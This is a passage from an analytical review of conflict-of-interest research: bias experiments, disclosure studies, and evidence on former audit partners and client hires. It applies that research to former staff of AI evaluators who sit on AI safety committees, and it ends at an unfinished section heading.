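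The other two experiments come closer to the position of someone who has changed jobs, because the participants served one side first and then tried to judge impartially. Each experiment put 112 paid volunteers (average age 24 in one and 22 in the other) into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their buyer or seller and also gave the experimenter a private valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent who came within $3 million of that figure earned a $3 bonus.

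| Average private valuation | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $7.8 million |
| Third experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million | $5.2 million |

The agents had the same facts and a reason to be accurate, but they still disagreed by more than a third of the professors' valuation in one experiment and by more than half in another. In the third experiment, every agent received a flat $9, so they gained nothing from helping their side.

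Agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25% were right. A committee member who promises to put an old job aside may therefore be sincere and still fail, so the promise gives colleagues little evidence either way.

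Moore and colleagues had predicted that money and closeness would both increase the bias. The second experiment compared a fixed fee, a share of the outcome and the hope of future business. The third compared agents who never met the person they worked for, agents who sat beside that person exchanging paperwork, and agents who first spent a few minutes chatting with that person about home towns, hobbies and the like. None of these conditions significantly changed the bias in the private valuations. Agents who never met their buyer or seller were biased towards that person by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but chance could account for the difference (p = 0.11).

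Taken at face value, these results favour identification over money or friendship as an explanation, since being on a side was enough to sway judgment. But with 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and condition, each combination had only about nine, too few to rule out a substantial effect. A few minutes of small talk is also a poor substitute for a friendship built over years in the same office.

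Financial incentives seemed to affect what agents told their own side. About half the agents on a fixed fee or a share of the outcome endorsed their buyer's or seller's valuation without changes, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did. The agents hoping for future business suggested more revisions, and two-thirds of the revisions pushed the valuation further in their side's favour. The statistical support is thin, because the printed chi-squared value implies a p-value of about 0.09, not below 0.05 as stated. Even so, the pattern is a reason to be wary of measuring scrutiny by counting questions. A committee member who wants to help an evaluator could ask it many questions, each of which gives it a chance to strengthen its case.

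The agents had also just seen a valuation from the person they worked for. Their private valuations followed those figures fairly closely (a correlation of 0.63), although the role still had an effect after Moore and colleagues controlled for the figures. Committee members with no tie to the evaluator also read its conclusion before forming their own, so part of this influence would affect everyone in the meeting. The bias was still present minutes after the role ended, but it may or may not last ten years.

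Researchers could test this more directly by giving directors an evaluator's report with a deliberate flaw and varying whether it came from an organisation the directors had once worked for. The share who noticed the flaw would estimate q, and the share of those who raised it would estimate s.

### Declaring the tie

If members underestimate their own bias, declaring the tie may not be enough for colleagues to correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied the effects of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In their task, as described in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), one person advised another on the value of a jar of coins, and the second earned money for guessing accurately. Advisers with a conflict of interest gained from a high guess. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that listeners who knew about the conflict generally discounted the advice too little. Disclosure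 could also make the advice worse, because advisers felt morally free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and had a strategic reason to exaggerate if they expected listeners to discount what they said.

Disclosure therefore helps the listener only if the extra discount is larger than the extra exaggeration. In an invented example, a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24, and the listener takes off $2 and guesses $22. With disclosure, the adviser says $27, and the listener takes off $4 and guesses $23, which is $1 further from the true amount even though the discount doubled.

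Later work supports this result more firmly for advisers than for listeners. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined strategic exaggeration and moral licence as separate mechanisms. Sunita Sah then repeated that article's main adviser study, in which advisers recommend house prices to people who know less than they do. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict. The replication itself showed little or no sign that disclosure made listeners discount the advice more or guess less accurately.

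Professionals may behave differently. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among financial and medical advisers, whose professional norms often put the client first. As the title suggests, the proposed reason is that declaring a conflict reminds advisers of their duty, which resembles Bauer's point about salience. The reminder may have less effect on former staff of AI evaluators than on former audit partners, because auditing has a long-established professional code, while the AI evaluation field is still drafting its standards.

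In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The burden of disclosure*, 2013) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could lower trust in an adviser's advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, when listeners felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. On a committee, a member might say, "I helped to found this organisation, and I think its report is sound." A colleague who now has doubts must either keep quiet or appear to insult the founder.

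Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans about research papers whose authors had a financial, professional or ideological stake in the results. In a 2025 version of the work, a conflict reduced trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average, with large differences between types of conflict. Because that figure also depends on how common conflicts are, Barrios and colleagues separately estimated that a conflicted paper was worth 39% less than an otherwise identical one without a conflict. Respondents were judging papers in a survey and not dealing with the authors in person, so how much they said they discount a conflict may differ from how much they discount it in practice.

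Researchers disagree about how reassuring the more favourable experiments are. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory tasks that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A listener who knows that can ignore the advice. A committee member who used to work for the evaluator is a harder case, because they probably believe what they say and may well be right. Colleagues who hear about the old job learn that the member could be biased, but not how much to discount the member's opinion, if at all.

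## Company data on former audit partners on audit committees

The ties in the experiments lasted a few minutes or existed only on a questionnaire. Company records show real ties between audit firms and former partners who now sit on the audit committees of the firms' clients. Because researchers can't read the committees' minutes, they infer how well a committee did its job from later events, such as whether the company corrected its accounts or replaced its auditor.

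The main American studies find that companies with an affiliated former partner on the committee do at least as well as other companies. A New Zealand study finds harm when the committee also buys a lot of consulting and other extra services from the member's old firm.

### How the comparison works

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic when other recorded characteristics stay the same. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a company later corrects its accounts, a common version is:

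log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + βA × A + βU × U + controls

Here p is the probability of the outcome and p / (1 − p) is its odds. A equals 1 if the committee has at least one affiliated former partner and 0 otherwise, and U is defined the same way for unaffiliated former partners. The controls are company characteristics, such as size, debt and profit, that might affect the outcome regardless of who sits on the committee.

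The baseline is a committee with no former partner, where A = 0 and U = 0. βU measures how companies with an unaffiliated former partner differ from that baseline, a difference that reflects general auditing expertise. βA reflects the same expertise plus whatever the tie adds, including loyalty and inside knowledge of the firm. The tie's contribution is therefore βA − βU.

When the outcome is a bad one, a negative coefficient indicates better results. If βA and βU are equally negative, expertise alone could explain the better results. If βA is closer to zero than βU, the tie may be cancelling some of the benefit of expertise. If βA is more negative than βU, the tie seems to help.

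A favourable βA doesn't by itself show that the tie is harmless. In the earlier invented example, the somewhat reluctant affiliated expert pursued more flaws than the outsider but fewer than the unaffiliated expert. In a regression, that expert would have a favourable βA even though the tie was harmful.

### What the outcomes measure

Researchers use five main outcomes, and a low figure on any of them has at least two possible explanations.

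| Outcome | What it is | Good reason for a low figure | Other reason for a low figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control weaknesses | Faults a company reports in its procedures for preventing accounting errors | The procedures work | Nobody looked hard |
| Abnormal accruals | Profit not yet matched by cash, beyond what the ordinary business explains | Managers are not adjusting profits | The model misjudges what is ordinary |
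| Restatements | Corrections to accounts the company has already published | The accounts were right the first time | The errors are still undiscovered |
| Nonaudit fees | Payments to the auditor for tax advice, consulting and other extra work | The committee is protecting the auditor's independence | The company needs little extra work |
| Auditor dismissals | Decisions to end the audit firm's appointment | The firm does good work | The committee is too loyal to the firm |

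The most serious kind of control fault is a material weakness. Early US rules, quoted in Ge and McVay (2005), defined this as a fault or combination of faults that left more than a remote chance that a material error would not be prevented or detected. A company can therefore have a material weakness in a year when its accounts are correct, for instance because the same employee approves and sends payments.

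Suppose a company records $10 million of sales and customers have so far paid $7 million, leaving $3 million of accruals. If a model based on similar companies predicts only $2 million, the other $1 million is called abnormal accruals. Managers may have booked sales too early, or the company may have slow-paying customers.

Of these outcomes, auditor dismissal reflects a committee's own behaviour most directly, because the committee decides whether to keep the auditor. A restatement is weaker evidence about any one committee member, because the accounts also depend on managers and auditors. None of these outcomes measures how many questions a member asked.

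### Reported weaknesses in internal controls

Naiker and Sharma's 2009 study in *The Accounting Review* was an early one to separate affiliated former partners from unaffiliated ones. They examined the weaknesses that companies reported under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened US financial reporting after Enron. Companies with either kind of former partner on the audit committee reported fewer weaknesses.

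The association has the same direction for both groups, so general expertise is a natural explanation. The shared direction also fits badly with the idea that affiliation destroys the value of having a former auditor on the committee. But the outcome measured is reported weaknesses, and a loyal member might have helped managers and the old firm keep a real weakness out of the report.

Naiker and Sharma tried to rule this out in two ways. They examined situations in which concealment seemed more likely and concluded that affiliated members were not letting managers avoid disclosure. They also found lower abnormal accruals at companies with affiliated members, after adjusting for company performance. If those members had been covering for managers who wanted to manipulate profits, abnormal accruals should have tended to be higher.

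The accruals result is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting to a weakness. But it covers only some of what could go wrong. For example, poor control over who can change the accounting software may persist for years without raising or lowering profits, so it would not show up in accruals.

### Buying extra work from the old firm

Nonaudit services provide a more direct test of favouritism because they give a member who wants to help former colleagues an easy way to do it. The audit committee has to approve these services in advance, the member's former firm gains revenue from them, and a company can often buy the same service elsewhere.

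In *Do Former Audit Firm Partners on Audit Committees Procure Greater Non-Audit Services* (2013), Naiker, Sharma and Sharma found that companies with former audit partners on the audit committee bought less nonaudit work from their auditor, whether or not the partners had worked for that auditor. Purchases also fell significantly after a former partner joined the committee.

The fall in consulting bought from the auditor after an appointment is better evidence than a comparison between companies at one time, because it partly removes permanent differences between them. A company that had always avoided buying consulting from its auditor would not show a drop. The appointment and the fall could still have a common cause, such as a new board chair who recruits a former partner and cuts the consulting budget in the same year. Even so, if affiliated members were steering work to their old firms,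 purchases should have risen.

By contrast, Sharma, Singh and Patel (2022) found in *Do Alma Mater Ties Between the Auditor and Audit Committee Affect Audit Quality?* that New Zealand companies with an alumnus of the audit firm on the committee bought more nonaudit services from that firm. The association grew stronger as the alumnus's tenure increased. According to the Australian National University, where Singh works, committees with affiliated retired partners generated on average 77% more revenue for the partners' old firms than other committees did.

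Madhukar Singh attributes this to money. Many large audit firms in the region required partners to leave at around 55 and in return paid them for life, often in amounts linked to the firm's earnings. A retired partner who approves a consulting contract with their old firm may therefore be adding to their own income. The presence of unaffiliated former partners, who get no such payments from the company's auditor, was not associated with how much nonaudit work the company bought.

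Audit quality was worse at companies that had both an affiliated member and high nonaudit purchases. Their abnormal accruals were higher, and their auditors were less likely to issue a modified opinion (an audit report that contains a reservation or warning). Sharma and colleagues also looked for a compensating benefit, such as a cheaper or quicker audit by a firm that had learned more about the company, and found no significant evidence of one. Because these findings concern affiliation combined with high purchases, they do not imply that an affiliated member who keeps purchases low damages the audit.

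Several differences between the countries could explain the conflict with the American results. New Zealand had no rule keeping recently retired partners off audit committees, auditors there faced a lower risk of lawsuits, and audit firms were competing for only about 180 listed companies. *Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee* explains that in the US, a firm may not audit a company if someone overseeing the company's financial reporting still has a financial interest in the firm. The American studies therefore mostly concern former partners who no longer received payments from their firm, while many of those in New Zealand probably still did.

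The money theory predicts this pattern, because favouritism appears where the payments continue and not where they have stopped. But the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of payments. With so few listed companies, a small number of large consulting contracts could also strongly affect the 77% average.

### Keeping the auditor

*Affiliated Former Partners on the Audit Committee*, by Brant Christensen, Thomas Omer, Marjorie Shelley and Paul Wong, is the largest of these studies whose full figures are public. They matched a database of directors' careers with records of who audited each company. The sample has 22,840 company-years (one company's record for one year) from 2004 to 2012. All the companies used one of the Big Four, the four largest audit firms.

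About 6% of company-years had an affiliated former partner on the audit committee, and 13% had an unaffiliated one. The figures below are before any controls.

| Former partners on the committee | Company-years | Dismissed the auditor in the next year | Later restated that year's accounts | Reported no weakness in a year later restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated only | 1,190 | 2% | 13% | 9% |
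| Unaffiliated only | 2,975 | 2% | 16% | 13% |
| Both | 83 | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| None | 18,592 | 4% | 16% | 13% |

The outcome in the last column is what Christensen and colleagues call late reporting of a material weakness. The company said its controls were sound, but a later restatement suggests they were not.

The regressions then adjusted for company characteristics such as size, profits, debt, how long the auditor had served and whether the chief executive or finance chief was a former partner. In this table, a negative number means the outcome is less likely than at companies without that kind of former partner.

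| Outcome | Affiliated coefficient (βA) | Unaffiliated coefficient (βU) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal in the next year | −0.435 | −0.289 |
| Restatement | −0.237 | −0.051 |
| Late reporting of a weakness | −0.298 | 0.036 |

All three coefficients for affiliated members were statistically significant, and none of those for unaffiliated members was. Christensen and colleagues concluded that affiliated members keep their old firms on for longer and improve the audits.

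The coefficient of −0.237 for restatements is easier to interpret as a change in probability. Restatements affected 16% of all company-years, so the odds were 0.16 / 0.84, or 0.190. Multiplying these odds by e^−0.237, or 0.789, gives 0.150, which corresponds to a probability of 0.150 / 1.150, or 13.1%. The estimate therefore amounts to about three fewer restated company-years in every 100.

Accounting Today's *Audit committees not compromised by big four alumni says study* reported that companies with affiliated committees were 21% less likely to misstate their results. That figure is the fall in the odds; the probability fell by about 18%, from 16% to 13.1%. The article also gives a 35% reduction for dismissals, but the distinction hardly matters there because dismissals are rare. Reducing the odds by 35% lowers a 3% chance to about 2%.

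Affiliated committees may dismiss their auditors less often out of loyalty or because they are satisfied with good work. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that better audits might explain why these committees keep their auditors, and leave the question for later research. They also surveyed 46 serving audit committee members, nearly all of whom had chaired a committee. The three factors these members ranked highest in judging an audit firm all concerned communication between the audit team and the committee.

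That fits the idea that inside knowledge of the firm improves an audit, but it doesn't rule out bias. A committee that judges its auditor mainly on communication may rate the firm highly because one member finds it easy to talk to.

### Fees, and whether a cheaper audit is a better one

Christensen and colleagues found that companies with an affiliated member paid about 3% less for their audits, or roughly $42,000 on an average fee of $1.4 million, while companies with an unaffiliated former partner paid about 7% more. The lower fees are the opposite of what we would expect if affiliated members were approving generous fees to enrich their old firms.

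Low fees rule out one sort of favour, but they may also mean that the auditor did less work. Christensen and colleagues argue that affiliated members make audits more efficient by helping the firm choose the right checks instead of adding more. As evidence, they found that the audit report came out about 1% sooner when the committee had an affiliated member, which is some 15 hours on an average of 64 days. But an auditor who did less work would also finish sooner.

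A second test provided a better argument. It found that a given amount of audit fees went with a greater reduction in restatements when the committee had an affiliated member. However, the printed coefficients imply that affiliation went with fewer restatements only where audit fees exceeded about half a million dollars, and with more restatements below that. If fees follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, roughly a sixth of the sample would be below that threshold.

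The estimate for small audits is imprecise, so it is weak evidence of harm. But it does mean that the average benefit may not apply to every company and the efficiency argument is strongest for companies with large, expensive audits.

### Does the tie explain the difference?

The tie can be credited with the better outcomes only if the coefficient for affiliated members (βA) differs from the one for unaffiliated members (βU). One coefficient can be significant and the other not, even when the gap between them is small enough to be chance. Christensen and colleagues tested affiliated committee members against affiliated managers, but they report no regression test of affiliated against unaffiliated members.

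The printed figures allow a rough test of whether affiliated and unaffiliated members differ, assuming the two estimates are independent. The p-value for the difference is about 0.7 for dismissals, 0.3 for restatements and 0.09 for late reporting, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. For audit fees it is well under 0.01, so the evidence of a difference is clearest there.

By the same calculation, the restatement data are compatible with the tie itself having anything from a cut of about 40% in the odds of restatement to an increase of about 20%. The best estimate is that the tie lowers the odds, but it could still be moderately harmful.

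The coefficients for unaffiliated members are imprecise, even though the sample has more than twice as many of them as affiliated members. This is probably because the weighting method gave the unaffiliated cases little weight. It made the comparison companies resemble those with an affiliated member, and only 83 companies with an affiliated member also had an unaffiliated one.

The groups differ a little more without controls. Companies with only affiliated members had significantly fewer restatements and late reports than companies with only unaffiliated ones. But both groups had auditor dismissal rates of about 2%, so the raw data give no reason to think that affiliated members are especially protective of the auditor.

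Results for committee chairs also make the dismissal finding harder to interpret. In more than 60% of the affiliated cases, a former partner chaired the committee. Among chairs, both affiliated and unaffiliated former partners were associated with the dismissal decision, which Christensen and colleagues interpret as a general preference for stability among chairs who have been audit partners. Among ordinary members, only affiliated former partners were associated with the decision, which is stronger evidence of loyalty to a particular firm.

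### How much data there really is

The conclusions depend on the 1,273 company-years, out of 22,840 in the sample, that had an affiliated member. Companies dismissed their auditors after between 19 and 30 of these. The exact count is unclear because the published percentages are rounded. A few more dismissals would have changed the result considerably.

Company-years are also not separate pieces of evidence, because a former partner usually stays on a committee for several years and one restatement can cover several years of accounts. If each affiliated member served for four years, the 1,273 company-years would come from only about 320 companies. Researchers commonly adjust for this by clustering, which treats a company's years as related. Christensen and colleagues did not, because they had too few observations per cluster and the clusters were uneven. Their p-values may therefore be too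 small.

The p-values for the predicted effects are also one-sided, so they count only chance results in the expected direction. Doubling them gives the more common two-sided p-values. The p-value for dismissals rises from 0.018 to 0.036, which is still significant at the 5% level, but the one for faster audit reports rises from 0.048 to 0.096, which is no longer significant.

Christensen and colleagues point out that two of the model's other estimates contradict earlier research. Companies whose auditor was an expert in their industry had about 47% higher odds of a restatement, and longer service by the auditor was also associated with more restatements. They suggest that the make-up of the sample or the other control variables may be responsible. Whatever produced these results could also have affected the estimate for affiliated members.

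Wong's summary of the research was more modest than the published article. In UC Davis' *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni*, he said that affiliated companies paid lower fees but "audit quality is no different than other companies". It is easier to defend the claim that the tie does no visible harm than the claim that it causes an improvement.

The Center for Audit Quality, a body that represents auditors of US public companies, funded the project, and Christensen acknowledged support from the foundation of Deloitte, a Big Four firm. Audit firms benefit if their retired partners can take these seats, so this funding is a reason to want a replication by people with no support from the firms, though it isn't evidence against any particular number.

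### Companies choose their directors

Companies that had a former audit partner, affiliated or unaffiliated, on the audit committee were larger and more profitable than the rest, so they might have had better accounts anyway.

Christensen and colleagues dealt with this through entropy balancing, which weights the comparison companies so that the two groups match on average. For example, about 29% of company-years with an affiliated member had a recent loss, compared with 37% of the others. Giving each loss-making company in the comparison group a weight of about 0.8 and each of the rest about 1.1 lowers the 37% to 29%. The method finds weights that match the groups on all the recorded characteristics at once.

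A regression can't control for factors that nobody recorded. For example, a careful finance director might both keep good books and ask for a committee member who understands the auditor. The company would then have few restatements because of the finance director, but the regression would show this as an effect of the committee member.

Comparing affiliated with unaffiliated members also does not reduce one form of selection. Christensen and colleagues note research that committee members face a growing risk of lawsuits over restatements, which gives retired partners a reason to be selective about the seats they accept. A partner who recently retired from the company's audit firm may know, from past work or friends at the firm, which of its clients have messy accounts, while an unaffiliated former partner is less likely to know. Affiliated members would then end up at companies with cleaner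 accounts even if they contributed nothing to the committee's oversight.

A good relationship with the auditor can lead to the affiliation as well as result from it. A company that gets on well with its auditor may ask the firm to suggest a retired partner for the committee, but such a company was already unlikely to dismiss the firm. In the sample, companies with an affiliated member but no unaffiliated one had been with their auditor for 13.5 years on average, compared with 11.8 years for those with only an unaffiliated member. The regressions control for the length of the relationship, but that is a crude measure of how happy a company is with its auditor.

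A former audit partner sometimes joins a company's audit committee before the company hires the partner's old firm. Christensen and colleagues analyzed each of the Big Four separately and found that companies with a former KPMG partner on the committee were more likely to choose KPMG the following year. They describe the evidence as weak, but it is still a sign that the tie may affect which firm gets the audit, before any question of audit quality arises.

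Results for managers raise a further doubt, because companies whose chief executive or finance chief was a former audit partner also had fewer restatements, whether the partner came from the current auditor or a different firm. In some tests, the association was stronger for managers from the current auditor than for committee members from that auditor. Managers don't oversee the audit, so better oversight cannot explain their result. Accounting skill could explain it, as could a tendency of well-run companies to hire former partners.

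A more persuasive test would follow the same member through a change of auditor, which ends the member's tie to the auditor without removing their expertise. But at most 30 auditor dismissals in this sample followed a year with an affiliated member, so the test would have had little data.

### Fewer faults, or fewer faults found

Reported weaknesses and restatements both require somebody to find a fault and disclose it. A committee with low q or low s, as defined earlier, might have a clean record because its members missed problems or let them pass.

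Companies often miss weaknesses or fail to report them. The American Accounting Association (2017) described earlier research that found only a minority of companies reported material weaknesses in time, and that criticised regulators for not punishing the rest. Similarly, in the 2004–2012 sample, companies had reported a weakness at the time in only 717 of the roughly 3,650 company-years for which they later restated their accounts, or about one in five.

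*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that first declared their controls sound, then reported material weaknesses for 2004 in an amended report, with 344 that reported them in the original one. Late discovery was more likely where nonaudit work made up a larger share of the auditor's fees, and less likely where the audit committee met more often.

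If former partners reduce nonaudit purchases, as in the 2013 American study, companies with affiliated members should be less prone to late discovery. But committees with only affiliated former partners met slightly less often than those with only unaffiliated ones, 4.75 times a year against 5.11. Christensen and colleagues suggest that they had fewer problems to discuss, but they may also have spent less time looking for them. The difference may also partly reflect missing data, because the study recorded companies without meeting data as having zero meetings.

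The auditor has its own reasons not to report weak controls. Bakke and Rowe (2026) describe their research on how audit firms respond when a partner issues an adverse opinion on a client's controls in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*. Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners who give adverse internal control* reported that those partners suffered professionally, most of all when the judgment was subjective or the client was important. A committee that wants to hear about weak controls may therefore have to press for the information and support the partner who provides it. An affiliated member might be good at both, or might sympathise with a former colleague who would rather not report the problem.

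Restatements are a better measure than reported weaknesses because an error often comes out whether or not the committee wanted to find it. But Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a restatement marks only the extreme end of poor audit quality, and that an audit without one may still be poor. Their measure of late reporting adds little independent evidence because it requires a restatement by definition, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.88.

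A committee that keeps its auditor out of loyalty may delay the discovery of errors, because a new audit firm has less reason to defend the old accounts. This effect is probably too small to explain the whole result. Affiliation lowered the estimated chance that the auditor would be dismissed by about one percentage point a year, so over three years about 3 more companies in 100 would keep their auditor. If a new auditor doubled the chance of a restatement from 16% to 32% (an invented figure), those 3 companies would account for about 0.5 points of the 2.9-point difference.

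### Ties that the American data leave out

Most of the former partners in the American studies already had weaker ties to their audit firm. Stock exchange rules counted them as independent directors only if they had left the firm at least three years earlier, and about 99% of the committee members in the 2019 study counted as independent.

This limits what the studies can show about the rule. Both studies in *The Accounting Review* concluded that the three-year wait may be unnecessary, and Christensen and colleagues warned that it could delay useful appointments. But good results among people who waited could also mean that the wait worked. To find out whether it is needed, researchers would have to compare these people with members who joined a committee soon after leaving the firm, and the rule makes such members scarce. For the same reason, the American data include almost no one comparable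 to a safety committee member who left an evaluator six months ago.

Personal friendship is also hard to see in these records. A Chinese study by He, Pittman, Rui and Wu found lower audit quality where committee members and auditors had social ties, such as a shared university. Christensen and colleagues reply that China had looser rules and that only 6% of that sample used a Big Four auditor. The Chinese study did not find lower quality among the Big Four clients.

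Christensen and colleagues also could not tell whether an affiliated member had once led the audit of the same company. This gap is serious because a partner who signed off on a company's accounting methods has more reason to defend them than one who worked for the same audit firm in a different city. US audit firms have since begun to name the lead partner on each audit in a public filing called Form AP, so researchers can now start to distinguish between these two kinds of former partner.

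## Company data on executives, friends, analysts and regulators

Former auditors also take jobs in their clients' finance departments, often straight from the audit firm, so researchers can study the recent ties that are missing from the audit committee data. Other studies cover committee members who went to the same university as the auditor, stock analysts who joined the boards of companies they had recommended, and government lawyers who left for private law firms. All these people differ from a safety committee member who used to work for the evaluator, but the differences are easy to name, and comparing the groups helps show which parts of a tie do harm.

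### Former auditors in the finance department

Scandals drew attention to people moving from audit firms to the companies those firms audited. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2002) list several in *The Auditor to Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management*. Until Waste Management had to correct its accounts, all its chief financial officers and chief accounting officers were former employees of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The vice president for finance at Global Crossing, a telecoms company, had led Andersen's audit there. At HIH Insurance, which collapsed in Australia, the chairman, the finance chief and three directors had worked for the audit firm. These cases explain the alarm but don't show that it was justified, because a list of scandals leaves out companies that hired their auditors' staff and kept honest books.

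In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, which then set independence rules for US auditors, described three ways an audit could be damaged when an auditor goes to work for the client. An auditor who hopes for a job with the client may stop being sceptical before leaving. After joining the client, the former auditor may know the audit plan well enough to get round it. Former colleagues still working on the audit may hesitate to challenge someone they liked or respected.

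An evaluator's employee who hopes for a seat on the safety committee could likewise judge the company too leniently before leaving. Getting round the tests is less of a worry, because committee members don't build the models being tested. Deference works in the opposite direction, because the committee member has to challenge former colleagues still at the evaluator.

Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, found that in 1998 and 1999, companies with a former partner of their current auditor as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals than other companies. The accruals were larger both in absolute size and in signed value, where positive and negative amounts offset each other. Larger signed accruals mean higher reported profits, which managers usually want.

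Accrual models work badly for companies with unusual results, so Menon and Williams also compared the companies with former partners to others that had performed similarly, and the results were consistent. They found that more companies with former partners than expected just met stock analysts' profit forecasts, and fewer just missed them. This is another warning sign, because a company about to earn 49 cents a share against a forecast of 50 can avoid disappointing investors by stretching one estimate.

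These results give clear reason for concern about former partners, but they mix officers with directors, and not every director sits on an audit committee. The roles differ because a committee member can only fail to object when a finance chief books a sale early. Naiker and Sharma's later study of audit committees alone found lower abnormal accruals at companies with affiliated members. The difference in role may explain the reversal, as may the timing, because Congress and the stock exchanges tightened the rules between the two periods.

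### Clean opinions for former colleagues

Managers partly determine accruals, so accruals measure the auditor's work only indirectly. Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, looked at audit opinions instead, and found that companies whose executives had once worked for the audit firm were significantly more likely than other companies to receive a clean opinion.

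Lennox also separated two ways such a tie can arise. In 71.3% of cases, an auditor had gone to work for one of the audit firm's clients. In others, the company had hired an executive's old firm as its auditor. Clean opinions were more common in both groups.

In the cases where the company hired the executive's old firm, the executive had not been auditing the company and so could not have gone easy on it in the hope of a job. Leniency before the move therefore can't be the whole explanation. The rest must come from the auditors' relationship with a former colleague or from the kind of company that chooses such an auditor. For example, a company with clean books might pick the finance chief's old firm for convenience, and any auditor would have given it a clean opinion.

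After a clean opinion, affiliated executives were also less likely to leave their jobs than unaffiliated ones. Lennox infers that companies value the tie more after a clean opinion. The same pattern would appear whether companies credit the executive with winning the auditor over, which would be worrying, or with preparing accounts that gave the auditor no reason to object, which would be harmless.

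Lennox's result is about the leniency of the evaluator, not of its overseer. By analogy, an AI company that hired a senior researcher from an evaluator might get more lenient reports from that evaluator, even if nobody on the safety committee had any tie to the evaluator.

### A result that changed between draft and publication

Geiger, North and O'Connell studied people who went directly from an audit firm to a senior finance job at its client, a quick move that the audit committee data almost never contain. For their 2002 draft, they searched news records from 1989 to 1999 and found 1,128 people hired into senior finance jobs. From these they drew 116 former audit managers and partners from the company's current auditor. They matched each with someone from outside public accounting who had taken a similar job at a similar company at about the same time. A second comparison group of 73 people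 came from other audit firms, so they had auditing expertise but no tie to the company's auditor, much like unaffiliated former partners on an audit committee.

In the year of the hire, absolute abnormal accruals were higher at the companies that had recruited from their own auditor. Geiger sent the draft to the SEC in December 2002 as a comment on a proposed rule, and said the findings supported limits on such hiring. The conclusion had changed by the time the research was published in a journal as *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005).

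| | 2002 draft | 2005 article |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison groups | Two, both of new hires | Three, including companies that kept their existing executives |
| Accruals before the move | No higher | No higher |
| Accruals after the move | Higher in the year of the hire | No higher |
| Regulators' concerns | Supported | Generally not supported |

The draft's result was fragile from the start. It used absolute accruals, which count large downward adjustments the same as large upward ones. The signed accruals of the companies that had hired from their own auditor averaged −0.3% of total assets, and 51% of them were positive, so there was no general push towards higher profits. A recruit who corrected estimates they knew from the audit to be out of date would also have produced large absolute accruals. When Geiger and colleagues compared all three groups together on total accruals, the companies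 that had hired from their own auditor differed significantly only from those that had hired from another audit firm.

The draft and the article agree about the period before the move, when the future employee may still have been auditing the company while negotiating for the job. In the draft, absolute abnormal accruals in the year before the move averaged 11.2% of total assets at the hiring companies and 10.4% at the matched ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. This is only slight reassurance that auditors don't go easy on a company before joining it, because accruals vary too widely between companies for a few favours to show up, and the draft could not establish that each recruit had worked on the new employer's audit.

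Geiger, Lennox and North (2007), in *The hiring of accounting and finance officers from audit firms*, studied a longer period, 1985 to 2002, and found reassuring results. Only 6.1% of the hires in their sample came directly from the company's auditor. These appointments were not associated with worse abnormal accruals afterwards, or with SEC enforcement releases about the company's accounts.

They also measured how much further each company's share price moved than normally expected over the three days around the announcement. Investors reacted more favourably to recruits from the auditor than to other appointments, mainly at smaller companies. Small companies may gain the most from a finance chief who already knows their systems. But current shareholders can also gain from a lenient audit as long as nobody notices. The enforcement result is better evidence that hiring from the auditor is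 harmless, although the SEC would miss most mild leniency.

### Giving the old firm the work

Former auditors can also favour their old firm by bringing it business. *Audit firm appointments, audit firm alumni, and audit committee independence* (Lennox and Park, 2007) found that companies appointed their officers' former audit firms more often than they appointed other firms. The tendency was weaker where the audit committee was more independent.

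Lennox and Park conclude that independent committees strengthen audit quality by deterring ties between officers and auditors. Their data fit the deterrence claim well. But the quality claim depends on whether those ties would have harmed the audits, and a record of appointments can't establish that. An officer who worked at an audit firm for ten years may recommend it because they know it's good.

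The people with the tie were officers, and the committee acted as a check on them. When a committee member has the tie, the other members have to act as the check. A safety committee could provide the same protection only if it had a say in choosing evaluators, and at OpenAI management signs the evaluators' contracts.

Executives can also meet an auditor by sitting on another company's board. *The Impact of CEO/CFO Outside Directorships on Auditor Selection and Audit Quality* studies companies that changed auditor, and counts the new auditor as connected if it already audited another company where the chief executive or finance chief was an outside director. Audit quality was lower with connected auditors, especially when the executive had been on the other company's audit committee.

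In these cases, directors formed ties to the auditor by serving on the board of a company it audited, including on the committee that oversees the auditor, rather than by having worked at the audit firm. If the same thing happens in AI, a safety committee member who never worked for an evaluator could form a tie to it after a few years of reading its reports and meeting its staff, and a list of former employers would not reveal that tie.

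### Friends and classmates

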